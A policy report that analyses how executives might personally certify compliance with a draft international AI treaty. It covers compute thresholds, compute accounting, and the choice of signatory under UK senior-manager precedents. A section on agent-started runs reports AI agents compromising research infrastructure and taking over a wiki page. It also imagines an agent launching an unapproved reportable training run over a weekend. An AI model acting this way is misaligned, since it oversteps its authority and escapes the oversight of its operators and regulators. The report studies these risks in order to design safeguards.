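# Executive certification of compliance with an international AI agreement under criminal penalty

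## Officer certification and AI agreements: the background

In officer certification, a named executive signs a statement about the company's compliance with a rule, and can be held personally criminally liable if the statement is knowingly false. American securities law has applied this to company accounts since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. This report is about its possible use in an international agreement on AI, where the statement would cover such things as how many AI chips a company operates and how much computation it has used to train its models. No such agreement is in force, so no law requires executives to certify compliance with one, but there are published proposals for agreements and a good deal of law on certification in other fields.

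Executive certification is worth considering because treaties bind states, while companies hold the facts on which an AI agreement would depend. A government can promise its rivals that nobody on its territory will train a model above a certain size, but it does not itself know what anybody is training. It has to ask the companies and then pass their answers on to foreign governments that have good reason to doubt them.

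### Compute, FLOP and chips

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a training run is a computation that adjusts them. Training runs include the long first run that produces a model and later runs, such as fine-tuning on narrower data or reinforcement learning, which adjusts the parameters based on how well the model scores on tasks. Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps.

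Specialised chips do this arithmetic. The usual yardstick is NVIDIA's H100, with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision (a common format for storing numbers), and analysts express the capacity of other chips in H100-equivalents. No chip keeps up its peak for long, because it waits for data from memory and from its neighbours. Engineers call the share of peak speed that a run achieves its utilisation. The size of a run is then

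training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

In a hypothetical case, 1,000 H100s run for 30 days. The total is about 1.03 × 10^24 FLOP at 40 percent utilisation and about 0.97 × 10^24 at 38 percent. People with the logs could look up whether the run exceeded 10^24 FLOP. An outsider with satellite pictures and a decent estimate of the power draw might get the number of chips and the dates roughly right, but would struggle to tell whether the run crossed that line.

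### The MIRI draft agreement

That figure of 10^24 is the ceiling in a full treaty text that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work in the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and think superintelligent AI built with present methods would plausibly lead to human extinction. They want to halt progress towards it, possibly for decades, but concede that the political will for this does not exist. The draft is useful here whether or not one shares its aim, because a certificate needs something definite to certify and the draft gives specific numbers. A milder agreement would face the same problem of establishing the facts.

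| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Report before the start, written approval, monitoring |
| Training run below 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
| Set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared facilities, under monitoring |

These limits are low. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the ceiling. The chip limit is consistent with the training limits. They estimate that 16 H100s, at 8-bit precision and 50 percent utilisation, would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

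Post-training means any training after a model's first long run, and the draft's definition also includes every further run on a model older than the agreement. The MIRI team explain in their commentary that the 10^23 limit is aimed at those older models, some of which anyone can already download and modify, but the article's wording is broader. An executive signing for a fine-tuning run on a new model would want to know which reading applies.

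The head of the draft's technical secretariat may change a FLOP threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council (initially the United States and China) approves it.

The MIRI team think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 are probably not much harder. They call it unclear how hard it would be to find one with 1,000 chips, and they expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. In the invented case above, 1,000 H100s crossed the prohibited threshold in a month. A run can therefore break the central rule of the agreement in a building small enough that foreign intelligence services might miss it. For runs of that size, the parties would rely heavily on what companies report.

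### From the executive to the foreign government

Suppose a company plans a training run of 5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is inside the monitored band. Its engineers estimate the total, and the company gives the estimate, the training code and the training data to an authority in its own country. Before training begins, the state reports the run to the Coalition Technical Body, the draft's international secretariat. American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve in writing. The state also files a register of its chip clusters, with locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. It must file the register within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force and update it at least every 90 days. The Technical Body passes everything it receives, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments.

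A declaration is the data that a company reports to its government, or that the government reports to the other parties. The verifier is the body or government that checks the declaration. An undeclared run is one large enough to be reportable that the company has kept out of its declarations.

Scher and colleagues assign most of these duties to states and let each state decide how to get the figures from its companies. An officer certificate would apply when a company gives its figures to the state. If a figure is false and the government reports it in good faith, the government still breaches its obligations to its treaty partners. Under Article XI of the draft, the Executive Council can respond to a violation by requiring the state to accept more monitoring, demanding that it give up AI hardware, or calling for sanctions against it. To hold the executive who signed the figure liable, the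 state needs an implementing law, a domestic statute that turns its treaty obligations into duties and offences for companies and people. The MIRI team cite the US Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 as an example.

The signature gives the foreign government some indirect evidence that the figure is accurate, because a particular person inside the company, with access to the records and a good deal to lose, was willing to vouch for it. The strength of that evidence depends almost entirely on what the courts in the company's home country would do to someone who lied.

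### Four things to verify

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper from July 2025, break the verifier's task into four subgoals:

1. Declared uses of computing power are accurate: models and their outputs came about in the way the company claims.
2. Declared uses are compliant: the models, data and code have the properties that the rules require.
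3. Known data centres hide no other use.
4. No hidden data centres exist, and no scattered collections of chips large enough for a violation.

A certificate would help with some of the four more than others. It fits the first well, since the company has the records and an officer can have someone check them. It may fit the third even better. "We ran nothing else on these machines" is hard for an outsider to confirm, but it is a statement of fact about the company's own equipment, and a person can be guilty of making it falsely. For the second, the certificate's usefulness depends on the rule. An officer can certify compliance with a FLOP ceiling from an accurate count, but if the rule is that a model must lack some dangerous capability, the officer would be vouching for a test result that experts may dispute. On the fourth, an officer can answer only for the company and perhaps its affiliates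 (companies that control it, that it controls, or that share a controller with it), and cannot certify that unrelated parties have no data centre.

To meet the subgoals, Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on personnel, and are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined party could evade the technical layers until research has advanced substantially, while the personnel layers could give some assurance with relatively little preparation. Officer certificates belong with the personnel layers. They need no new hardware, and they share the weakness that people can lie and persuade colleagues to lie with them.

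### A device assembled from other fields

The six layers do not include a signature by a company officer. Articles I to XII of the MIRI draft, which contain its rules on training, chips, research, inspections and enforcement, do not require one either, though some clauses come close. Article VII lists a declaration of workloads by the cluster's operator among the possible methods of checking how chips are used, and the secretariat could test the declaration by running the same workloads again. However, no named person signs it, and the article attaches no penalty to a false one. Article IX obliges each state to set up a domestic agency and to punish people and organisations for forbidden research. Article X protects whistleblowers who report the "falsification of declarations", so Scher and colleagues clearly foresaw false declarations, but they did not write an offence for them. The only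 certificates in these articles record the destruction of chips and the end of a violation.

The officer certificate for an AI agreement is therefore put together from precedents in other fields, namely certified accounts in securities law and the compliance officers banks appoint to guard against money laundering. The certificate has four parts.

The first is a signatory, the certifying officer, who is personally answerable for the truth of what they sign. The second is the statement. It might be a pre-run certificate, which describes a planned training run, or a periodic certificate, which describes what the company did over a past period, such as a quarter. Compute figures are partly estimates, so the statement needs a tolerance, a stated margin within which the certified figure may differ from the true one. The law also needs a test of materiality to separate errors that matter from trivial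 ones, such as a wrong serial number. The third is the mental element, meaning what the officer must have known or intended to be guilty. It distinguishes an honest mistake from a lie, since both can produce the same wrong figure. The fourth is the sanction, which in the arrangement considered here includes criminal punishment of the officer as an individual.

All of this depends on a state that is willing to prosecute. Baker and colleagues count a verification method as internationally effective only if it works against states determined to conceal their non-compliance, and officer certification fails that standard. If a government orders a secret training run, the executive who signs a false certificate is doing what the government wants, and no prosecutor in that country will bring a case. The certificate might even do harm by making a false declaration look more credible. Certification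 is meant for cases where the government intends to comply but a company, or somebody inside one, deceives it. Against a state that cheats, the other parties have inspections, sensors and spies, and an officer's signature adds very little.

### The position in late 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI company chiefs signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's current term for AI). The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. They agreed that companies training frontier models should have internal controls, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee them all. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements,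 though Trump called it morally binding. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it also names no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

The accord has little beyond the signatory among the four parts of an officer certificate. Its text is a promise about future conduct, which can be broken but is hard to call false on the day of signing. It has no mental element, because it creates no offence, and it has no sanction. It is also unclear what the signature is worth once the signatory leaves. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* mentions that Jensen Huang was no longer NVIDIA's chief executive by 20 November. A certificate about past facts avoids this problem if the implementing law keeps former officers answerable for what they signed while in office.

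The United States and China have a dialogue on AI but no treaty. China's commerce ministry said in September that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI during trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After the Washington summit later that month, both governments announced a standing dialogue and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which agree in substance, though one uses the term "SI" and the other "AI". In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). As of 17 November, the next round had not yet taken place,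 and public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

In the latest development, Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed orally that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* found that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. It is unclear whether Washington wants a firmer agreement. VOA quotes Trump opposing "any form of globalist regulation", while Mint cites a Fox News report in which he said that he and Xi both want regulations.

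Even the incident channel, which is much more modest than a cap on training, depends on companies reporting to their governments. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said that before either government can warn the other, each needs a domestic system that requires its major AI companies to report serious incidents.

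## What the certificate says

The MIRI draft has no wording for an officer certificate, so the one below is this report's illustration. It is a periodic certificate for a 91-day quarter and uses the draft's thresholds. A run is reportable above 10^22 FLOP.

> I certify on behalf of the company that:
>
> 1. Annex A lists every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents that the company owned, rented or controlled during the quarter.
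> 2. Annex B lists every reportable training run that appears in the company's records for the quarter.
> 3. The computation given for each run in Annex B is within the permitted tolerance of the true figure.
> 4. No other reportable training run took place on any chips that the company owned, rented or controlled, and I know of no reason to think otherwise.
> 5. Before signing, I ordered the inquiry described in Annex C and read its results.

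The certificate includes two statements to cover missing runs because a run can be missing from Annex B for two reasons. If the run is in the company's logs but was left out of the annex, the logs disprove the statement about recorded runs. If the run was never logged, Annex B matches the records, and only the statement that no other run took place is false.

Some of these are statements of fact, one is about what the officer believes, and one is about a process.

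| Statement | Kind | What makes it false |
|---|---|---|
| Annex A lists every cluster | Fact | One missing cluster, whatever the reason |
| Annex B lists every recorded run | Fact | A reportable run in the logs but not in the annex |
| The figures are within tolerance | Fact, resting on an estimate | A true total outside the margin |
| No other run took place | Fact | A single such run, even if nobody knew of it |
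| The officer knows of no reason to think otherwise | Belief | A credible warning that the officer had seen, even if it later proved groundless |
| The officer ordered an inquiry and read its results | Process | An inquiry that the officer never ordered, or results left unread |

Factual statements are the most useful to a foreign government because logs or inspections can disprove them. A prosecutor needs emails or colleagues' testimony to show that an officer had reason for doubt, and wording such as "to my knowledge" would make more of the certificate depend on such evidence. The statement about the inquiry is the easiest to check, but staff can follow every step in Annex C and still miss a run if the steps were wrong. I would still keep that statement, because an officer who prefers not to know must then either make the inquiry or lie about having made it.

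Baker and colleagues built their framework on the International Atomic Energy Agency's distinction between the correctness and the completeness of a nuclear declaration. The tolerance statement is about correctness, while the list of clusters and the claim that no other run took place are about completeness, which is much harder to establish.

### Developer X

Developer X is a fictional company with 5,500 H100-equivalents. It has 4,000 in its own data centre at home and rents 1,000 from a cloud provider. A foreign subsidiary, 60 percent owned by X, has the other 500. All three clusters belong in Annex A, though X's officer will know much less about the rented and foreign chips than about those in X's own data centre.

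During the quarter X declared one training run. It used the whole home cluster for 5.85 days (505,440 seconds) at 40 percent utilisation:

4,000 × 989 trillion × 0.40 × 505,440 ≈ 8 × 10^23 FLOP

That is below the draft's ceiling of 10^24 but far above the reporting threshold, so X needed approval and, let us assume, got it.

### The claim that no other run took place

The company can support the claim that X's declared run happened by producing the model, the code and the logs. X has no comparable object to produce as evidence that nothing else happened. Baker and colleagues find a similar difference for verifiers, who can check a rule that requires a company to run some workload by checking that workload alone. When a rule forbids a kind of workload altogether, verifiers also need an account of the rest of the computing and some assurance that there are no hidden chips.

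The declared run used 6.4 percent of the home cluster's time in the 91-day quarter, which left room for about fourteen more runs of that size.

The chips were probably in use in the meantime. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that after the company put extra security restrictions on its Astra model on 7 August, the chips allocated to Astra-class work fell by 59.2 percent within a week. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. These figures cover only the reinforcement-learning workloads that OpenAI analysed, but they suggest that developers fill spare capacity quickly and that an officer at X would have to explain a great deal of chip use.

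One chip working for one hour is a chip-hour, and X's home cluster has about 8.7 million of them in a quarter. At 40 percent utilisation, runs of various sizes would take up the following amounts:

| Run on the home cluster | Time | Chip-hours | Share of the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (reporting threshold) | 1 hour 45 minutes | 7,000 | 0.08% |
| 8 × 10^23 FLOP (declared run) | 5.85 days | 562,000 | 6.4% |
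| 10^24 FLOP (ceiling) | 7.3 days | 702,000 | 8.0% |

Here a verifier would measure how much computing took place and check that declared work explains a high enough fraction of it, which Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. They think chip-hours are fairly easy to count, since electricity meters can show when servers are active and the industry already bills by the chip-hour. It is harder to tell how much arithmetic a chip did in an hour, because utilisation can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent. A company could exaggerate how long a legitimate job took and use the surplus hours for something else. One remedy they suggest is to assume that declared jobs ran efficiently, which leaves any surplus hours unexplained.

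How complete the account must be depends on the size of the run it is meant to rule out. If X explains 93 percent of its home chip time, the remainder, at the same utilisation, is too small for a run that breaks the ceiling. Even if X explains 99.9 percent, the remainder is large enough for a reportable run. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for thousands of chips working over several months, and they warn that a small fraction of all computing could fall within the margin of error. For runs near the reporting threshold, the officer is therefore vouching for something that the instruments may be unable to confirm, which is a good reason to ask for the statement but also a reason not to rely on it too heavily.

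Proposals differ on how detailed the account must be. For rules that cover only AI development, Baker and colleagues think a verifier can establish how much computing went into development and how much into other purposes, then check only the development part in detail. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, expects totals alone to be insufficient against covert development and proposes capturing evidence that identifies every workload, whatever its purpose. His working draft also covers rules other than a FLOP ceiling, including bans on particular uses of AI, and a verifier could learn little about compliance with those bans from totals.

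Even for a ceiling, though, the split between training and inference (running a finished model) looks too coarse. Baker and colleagues themselves note that using finished models to produce training data, which is inference, may be a growing part of training. X's account should therefore list each job and the chips, hours and models it used.

A gap in that account would not prove the officer's claim false. Cankaya points out that a mismatch in technical records can come from evasion, a random hardware error or a mistake by the checking software, and that no one can tell which from the mismatch alone.

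### What counts as one training run

The MIRI draft's definition of a training run is broad enough to include large hyperparameter searches, in which engineers train many trial versions of a model to find good settings. But the definition gives no rule for where one run ends and the next begins, and X would need one in several fairly ordinary situations.

Failed runs make it unclear how much computation an officer should count. Engineers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, so that they can go back to one when something breaks. Suppose a fault in X's run had forced them to go back two days and repeat the work. The finished model would still be the product of 8 × 10^23 FLOP of training, but the chips would have done about 1.07 × 10^24. The run would be lawful if the officer counted only the work that went into the finished model, but prohibited if the officer also counted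 the discarded work. The draft requires an estimate of "the total FLOP to be used" before training, which suggests counting everything, but X cannot know in advance how much will go wrong.

Restarts raise a further problem if the engineers change the training procedure before they resume. Under the draft, the secretariat approves a set of small modifications in advance, but a larger change might make the restart a new run that needs its own approval. One of the possible treaty rules Cankaya lists would have developers give an independent body a cryptographic commitment to each checkpoint, which acts as a fingerprint without revealing the checkpoint's contents. X could then show which checkpoint it had restarted from, and would find it hard to substitute another one later.

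Repeated fine-tuning presents the opposite difficulty, because each update is small. Say X updates a customer-service model every week, using 8 × 10^21 FLOP each time, which is below the reporting threshold. After thirteen weeks the updates total 1.04 × 10^23 FLOP, about ten times that threshold and slightly more than the draft allows for a post-training run. The draft's thresholds apply to each run, and its definitions do not add successive runs together. Article VIII restricts research on training methods designed to evade the thresholds, which might apply to a company that split up a large run on purpose, but X has an innocent reason to train weekly.

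Suppose X uses a large model to write text and trains a smaller model on it, a technique known as distillation. Writing the text takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP and training takes 3 × 10^23. Writing text does not adjust any parameters, so on the natural reading of the draft only the training counts and X is well under the ceiling, although the sum would be over it. In reinforcement learning, a model also produces text, but as part of the process that adjusts its parameters, so there is a decent argument for counting that computation. Two companies could therefore do fairly similar things and certify very different totals. If the large model belonged to somebody else, X might not even know how much computation the text took.

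Finally, Scher and colleagues define a covered cluster as one with more than 16 H100-equivalents, but describe exempt chips as sets with less than 16. A set of exactly 16 fits neither description, though it is presumably exempt because it is not a covered cluster. X could leave it out of Annex A without making the statement about clusters false.

Such a set can still reach the reporting threshold in 7.3 days at half of its 8-bit peak speed, because the draft counts 8-bit operations in full. Over a quarter, 16 chips could do about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, twelve times the threshold. The illustrative certificate therefore states that there were no other runs on any of the company's chips, whether or not they are in a listed cluster.

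X might also split one run between the small set and the home cluster, keeping each part below the threshold. Baker and colleagues anticipate that small violations on declared and undeclared hardware could add up to a large one. They suggest a buffer, such as halving the threshold for each check.

A stricter definition could add up all training on a model and its descendants, but a model that stayed in use for long enough would then reach the ceiling through routine updates. Until the parties settle such points, it seems safer for the officer to certify quantities and leave the classification to the authorities. Annex B would then cover every model that received more than 10^22 FLOP during the quarter, with separate figures for the surviving training, discarded attempts, earlier training and the production of data. The officer's guilt would depend on whether those figures were honest, and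 any dispute about the meaning of "run" would remain between governments. X would have to reveal more about its methods and would probably object.

### Runs started by AI agents

The illustrative certificate covers any run that "took place", whoever started it. Wording such as "the company's staff started no other run" would leave out runs started by AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, including writing and launching programs.

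Agents now do much of the work at the companies that train the largest models. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, a figure Fortune (2026) also reported. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours in total than people. OpenAI says that researchers' agents start other agents, and that monitoring training runs is among the uses that grew notably during the year. The number of experiments per active experimenter in August was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025.

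Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can rerun published research from its code and data. Success rates rose from roughly 20 percent in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later. In machine learning, rerunning a study can involve training a model.

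Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found in January 2026 that information on automated AI research depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, recommended that Anthropic use larger samples and different framing in its surveys of internal model use. The exact percentages may be wrong, but an officer can hardly assume that a person started every job on the company's chips.

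People still make the larger decisions. OpenAI reports that humans decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems, and that over half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. But starting a reportable run need not be a large decision, since one takes less than two hours on X's home cluster.

In a hypothetical case, a researcher at X asks an agent to improve a model's score on a coding test over the weekend. The agent finds the home cluster idle and fine-tunes the model on all 4,000 chips for two hours, using 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP. On Monday the agent reports a better score, and the researcher does not ask how the agent achieved it. The officer's claim that X had no undeclared runs is now false, although nobody at the company has lied.

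OpenAI's account does not mention an agent starting a reportable run in this way, so the case is hypothetical. But the company's agents have exceeded their authority in other ways. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Fortune reported in September that a different group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page.

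For X, the weekend run shows how much depends on Annex C. If the inquiry consists only of asking team leaders whether they started any undeclared runs, they will all truthfully answer no. The inquiry has to include checking the records of the software that assigns jobs to chips and comparing them with power use, in case the records are incomplete. If agents help compile the results, somebody should check that the agents cannot alter the underlying logs.

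Under Article IV of the MIRI draft, a state that discovers a run above the thresholds must report it and, if it is still going, halt it. A two-hour run would finish long before the state could halt it. X could do more by preventing agents from launching large jobs without a person's approval. A limit of 3,500 chip-hours, for example, is about half of what a reportable run needs at 40 percent utilisation. The limit would have to apply to the total for each model, since an agent could otherwise split a large run into several smaller jobs. The officer could then certify that the limit was in force throughout the quarter, a positive claim that an inspector can test.

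## Which executives sign

Developer X has at least six plausible candidates to sign its certificate. A good signatory would pass four tests:

1. Authority: they can stop a training run, and it stays stopped when the research team objects.
2. Access: they can see job logs, power readings and cloud bills without needing permission from the people they are checking.
3. Resources: they have the money and staff to check those records. X's 5,500 chips have about 12 million chip-hours between them in a quarter.
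4. Independence: their pay and position do not depend on the people who would gain from a breach.

The officer who signs needs the authority to stop runs, even though a periodic certificate describes the past. An officer who finds an unapproved run in week six but cannot stop it can only report it, or refuse to sign the certificate in week thirteen. For runs as short as the one an agent started at X over a weekend, the officer also needs the authority to set limits on jobs in advance.

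Independence is always a matter of degree, since an executive who owns shares in an AI company gains something when its models improve.

### The candidates

Chief executives can stop any training run at their company and pay for any inquiry. But they learn most of what they know about the chips from subordinates, and they are hardly independent, since they have as much to gain from a better model as anybody else there.

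A chief technology officer or chief scientist would recognise a reportable run as soon as they saw the logs. But they may have ordered the run themselves, and they manage the engineers whose work needs checking.

The head of computing infrastructure controls the software that assigns jobs to chips, so they can see a job and stop it, though a superior can overrule them. They know less about rented and foreign chips, and they may not be able to tell from a log of chips and hours whether a job was training a model or running one. They get less credit for a new model than the researchers do, but they may well report to someone who gets a lot of it.

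The best-known officer certificates concern company accounts, which is a reason to have finance chiefs sign. Their staff are also used to reconciling records, and could check the list of clusters in Annex A against bills for chips, cloud services and electricity. But the weekend run used idle chips that X already owned, so it would barely have shown in the accounts, and the finance chief could not have prevented it by refusing to pay for something.

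A chief compliance or safety officer's authority depends almost entirely on what the company grants. The officer may have the right to halt training and read any log, but a chief executive who granted those rights can usually withdraw them. The job is meant to be independent of the research team, but that independence means little if the chief executive sets the officer's bonus.

An outside board member is even further from the research team, but mostly sees what management puts in the board papers, and a single director normally cannot give orders to engineers. The White House accord gives these directors an oversight role, but the National Law Review points out that it does not specify what they must do when an auditor finds a serious problem.

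The ratings below are rough judgements about a typical developer, and a particular company could differ.

| Role | Authority | Access | Resources | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Strong | Partial | Strong | Weak |
| Chief technology officer or chief scientist | Strong | Strong | Partial | Weak |
| Head of computing infrastructure | Partial | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| Finance chief | Weak | Partial | Partial | Partial |
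| Chief compliance or safety officer | Weak, unless the law grants a power to halt runs | Partial | Partial | Strong, if the board protects the post |
| Outside board member | Weak | Weak | Partial | Strong |

Nobody passes all four tests, though some failures are easier to fix than others. A law can require the company to give an executive access and a budget, but it can't easily give a subordinate real power over their boss or make a founder indifferent to the company's success.

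### Power, knowledge and blame

The chief executive seems the right main signatory, provided that a serious inquiry backs the certificate, because nobody else can make the whole company answer questions. The usual objection is that chief executives will sign whatever their staff prepare. One who knows little is also fairly safe if the offence requires knowledge. But the illustrative certificate obliges its signatory to order an inquiry and read the results, and a chief executive who risks prosecution has a reason to demand signed answers from subordinates first.

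A technical signatory knows the facts but may be unable to resist pressure from above. The law could help by keeping their statement narrow, so that the head of infrastructure, for example, vouches only for the logs, and by letting them tell the government directly if they refuse to sign. The chief executive could still replace them with someone willing to sign, but inspectors would know from the reported refusal what to investigate.

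The objection to having compliance officers sign is partly about fairness, since they would be certifying decisions that other people made, and the company could easily blame them when something went wrong. Compliance officers in banking face a similar problem. It helps if they certify only how they carried out the inquiry and keep a written record of any advice the chief executive rejected. Leaving them out would protect them better, but then no one whose job is to look for wrongdoing would sign.

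All three replies lead towards requiring several signatures, but each signatory may then rely on the others. British financial regulators have a decade of experience dividing responsibility between named people.

### The UK Senior Managers Regime

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime is law in the United Kingdom, but only for finance. It has applied to banks since 2016 and now covers most other authorised financial firms. Its regulators are the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. The regime uses "certification" in a different sense from this report. National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026) explains that firms must certify every year that certain staff below the top level are fit and proper.

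The part that matters for AI concerns senior managers, most of whom need a regulator's approval before they start. Each has a statement of responsibilities recording what they answer for. Under the FCA's *Senior managers and certification regime* rules, banks, insurers and the larger firms of other kinds must also keep a "management responsibilities map" showing names, reporting lines and everybody's responsibilities. The map should show that there are no gaps in responsibility. A firm that shares or divides one of the responsibilities on the FCA's list must record its reasons, and should explain how the people concerned will carry it out. If X had to keep such a map, it could have several signatories but would have to decide in advance which of them answered for each statement.

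Senior managers also have a duty of responsibility. If misconduct occurs in a manager's part of the business, the FCA can act against the manager, but it must prove that they did not take reasonable steps. Doyle Clayton, a law firm, describes this as an objective test of what a reasonable manager with the same role and knowledge would have done. Sanctions can include a significant fine or a ban. According to Skillcast, a compliance training company, the factors in the FCA's guidance include how long the manager had been in the role, whether there was an orderly handover, what information they had and how they used it, and how they delegated.

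A manager can breach this duty without making a false statement. At X, a head of infrastructure who let agents start jobs of any size might breach an equivalent duty even without signing anything. A chief executive who knew about the weekend run and signed anyway would be liable under an officer certification rule. An implementing law could combine a civil duty to take reasonable steps with a criminal offence limited to false statements.

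It is harder to tell how much the British regime has achieved. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) says the regime is widely regarded as having made firms safer and sounder, but the PRA is not a neutral judge of its own rules. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) summarises 58 consultation responses and gives no figures for how many managers the regulators have punished. An enforcement record would be better evidence than these opinions, which don't show whether managers behave better because they fear a penalty. Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026) reports the FCA's estimate that compliance costs the firms it covers £434.5 million a year.

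Ministers and regulators are now cutting that burden. They consulted in July 2025, and most of the first changes took effect on 24 April 2026. On 22 October the two regulators proposed a second set, which they intend to introduce in the second half of 2027. These changes depend on the UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026), which had passed the Lords and was before the Commons in late November.

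The October proposals would abolish the yearly certificates for staff. Several respondents had told HM Treasury that the certificates had become a formality that added little to firms' own records. Many respondents were firms that would save money, or trade bodies that represent them, so their criticism deserves somewhat less weight. It is still a reason not to ask several hundred engineers at X to sign something every quarter.

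The FCA would also delete most of the responsibilities that firms must assign to a named manager. Travers Smith's *FCA SMCR Review* (2026) explains that ordinary firms would keep only three: the senior managers regime itself, financial crime, and the rules on clients' assets. The regulators seem to think a short list is worth keeping even when they want to cut costs, and a short list would probably be enough for an AI law too.

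For some posts, including heads of internal audit and the chairs of certain board committees, firms would notify the regulator instead of asking for approval. Katten notes that these managers would still have the duty of responsibility. Lawyers cited in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warned that leaving appointments to companies could let in unsuitable people. An AI authority would have far fewer officers to vet, which strengthens the case for prior approval. Approval need not be slow, since the PRA cut its median time for deciding senior manager cases from 62 days to 28 in about a year.

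### Vacancies, acting officers and resignations

Someone must sign the quarterly certificate even when the usual signatory is ill or has just left. British firms can cover a temporary or reasonably unforeseen vacancy with someone the regulators have not approved. Until April, the firm had to apply for approval and receive a decision within 12 weeks. Now it only has to apply within 12 weeks, and the regulators have up to three more months to decide.

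Twelve weeks plus three months is about 175 days, in which a company filing every 91 days would reach at least one filing date, and usually two. The FCA now proposes to extend the 12 weeks to 18 for the functions it oversees, and to drop the condition that the absence be unforeseen. These periods suit a bank recruiting a finance director, but they are too long for an AI certificate. X should instead name in advance a deputy whom the authority has already approved, and the filing date should not move.

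The deputy ought to sign under the same penalty as the usual officer. When the PRA consulted on this point, most of those who commented asked it to be proportionate, and one respondent called it unreasonable to hold an interim manager to the standard for a permanent one. The PRA still applied its conduct rules for senior managers to interim ones, noting that it already considers time in the role when it decides whether someone took reasonable steps. That seems a sensible compromise for AI as well. A deputy who had held the role for only a few days could say so in the certificate, and inspectors could take that into account.

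Resignation is the more awkward case because an officer may leave to avoid signing. Suppose X's chief executive learns of an undeclared run in week ten and resigns in week twelve. The successor then signs a false certificate in good faith, and neither executive has knowingly made a false statement.

The FCA's handover rules deal with part of this problem. A firm must take all reasonable steps to give an incoming senior manager the information they need. This should cover possible rule breaches and regulators' unresolved concerns, and include opinions as well as facts. The departing manager can set this out in a handover certificate, although the FCA accepts that it will sometimes be impractical to ask for one. Travers Smith reports that the October proposals would keep the duty to ensure an effective handover.

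An AI law should be stricter and require a departing officer to certify the part of the quarter they served, under the usual penalty. Some officers will refuse, perhaps on legal advice, and others will be too ill to sign. In either case the company should tell the authority within days, and an unexplained refusal would be a good reason for an inspection.

The authority also has to know who held the post and when. Since April, British firms have had up to six months to send the regulators an updated statement of responsibilities, and if several changes occur in that time, they need to send only the latest version. Under that rule, someone at X could take the post, sign a certificate and leave before the authority had heard of them. The October proposals would end routine updates, though firms would have to keep superseded statements for six or ten years. X should also keep its old statements,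 since a false certificate may come to light long after the signatory has left, but it should report changes immediately.

### Officers abroad, larger groups and state bodies

The person who decides what X trains may work for a parent company in another country. The British regime covers accountable people wherever they live, including those at a parent or sister company who have significant influence over the British firm. Since April it has also covered some people who control a firm, if they influence its day-to-day management.

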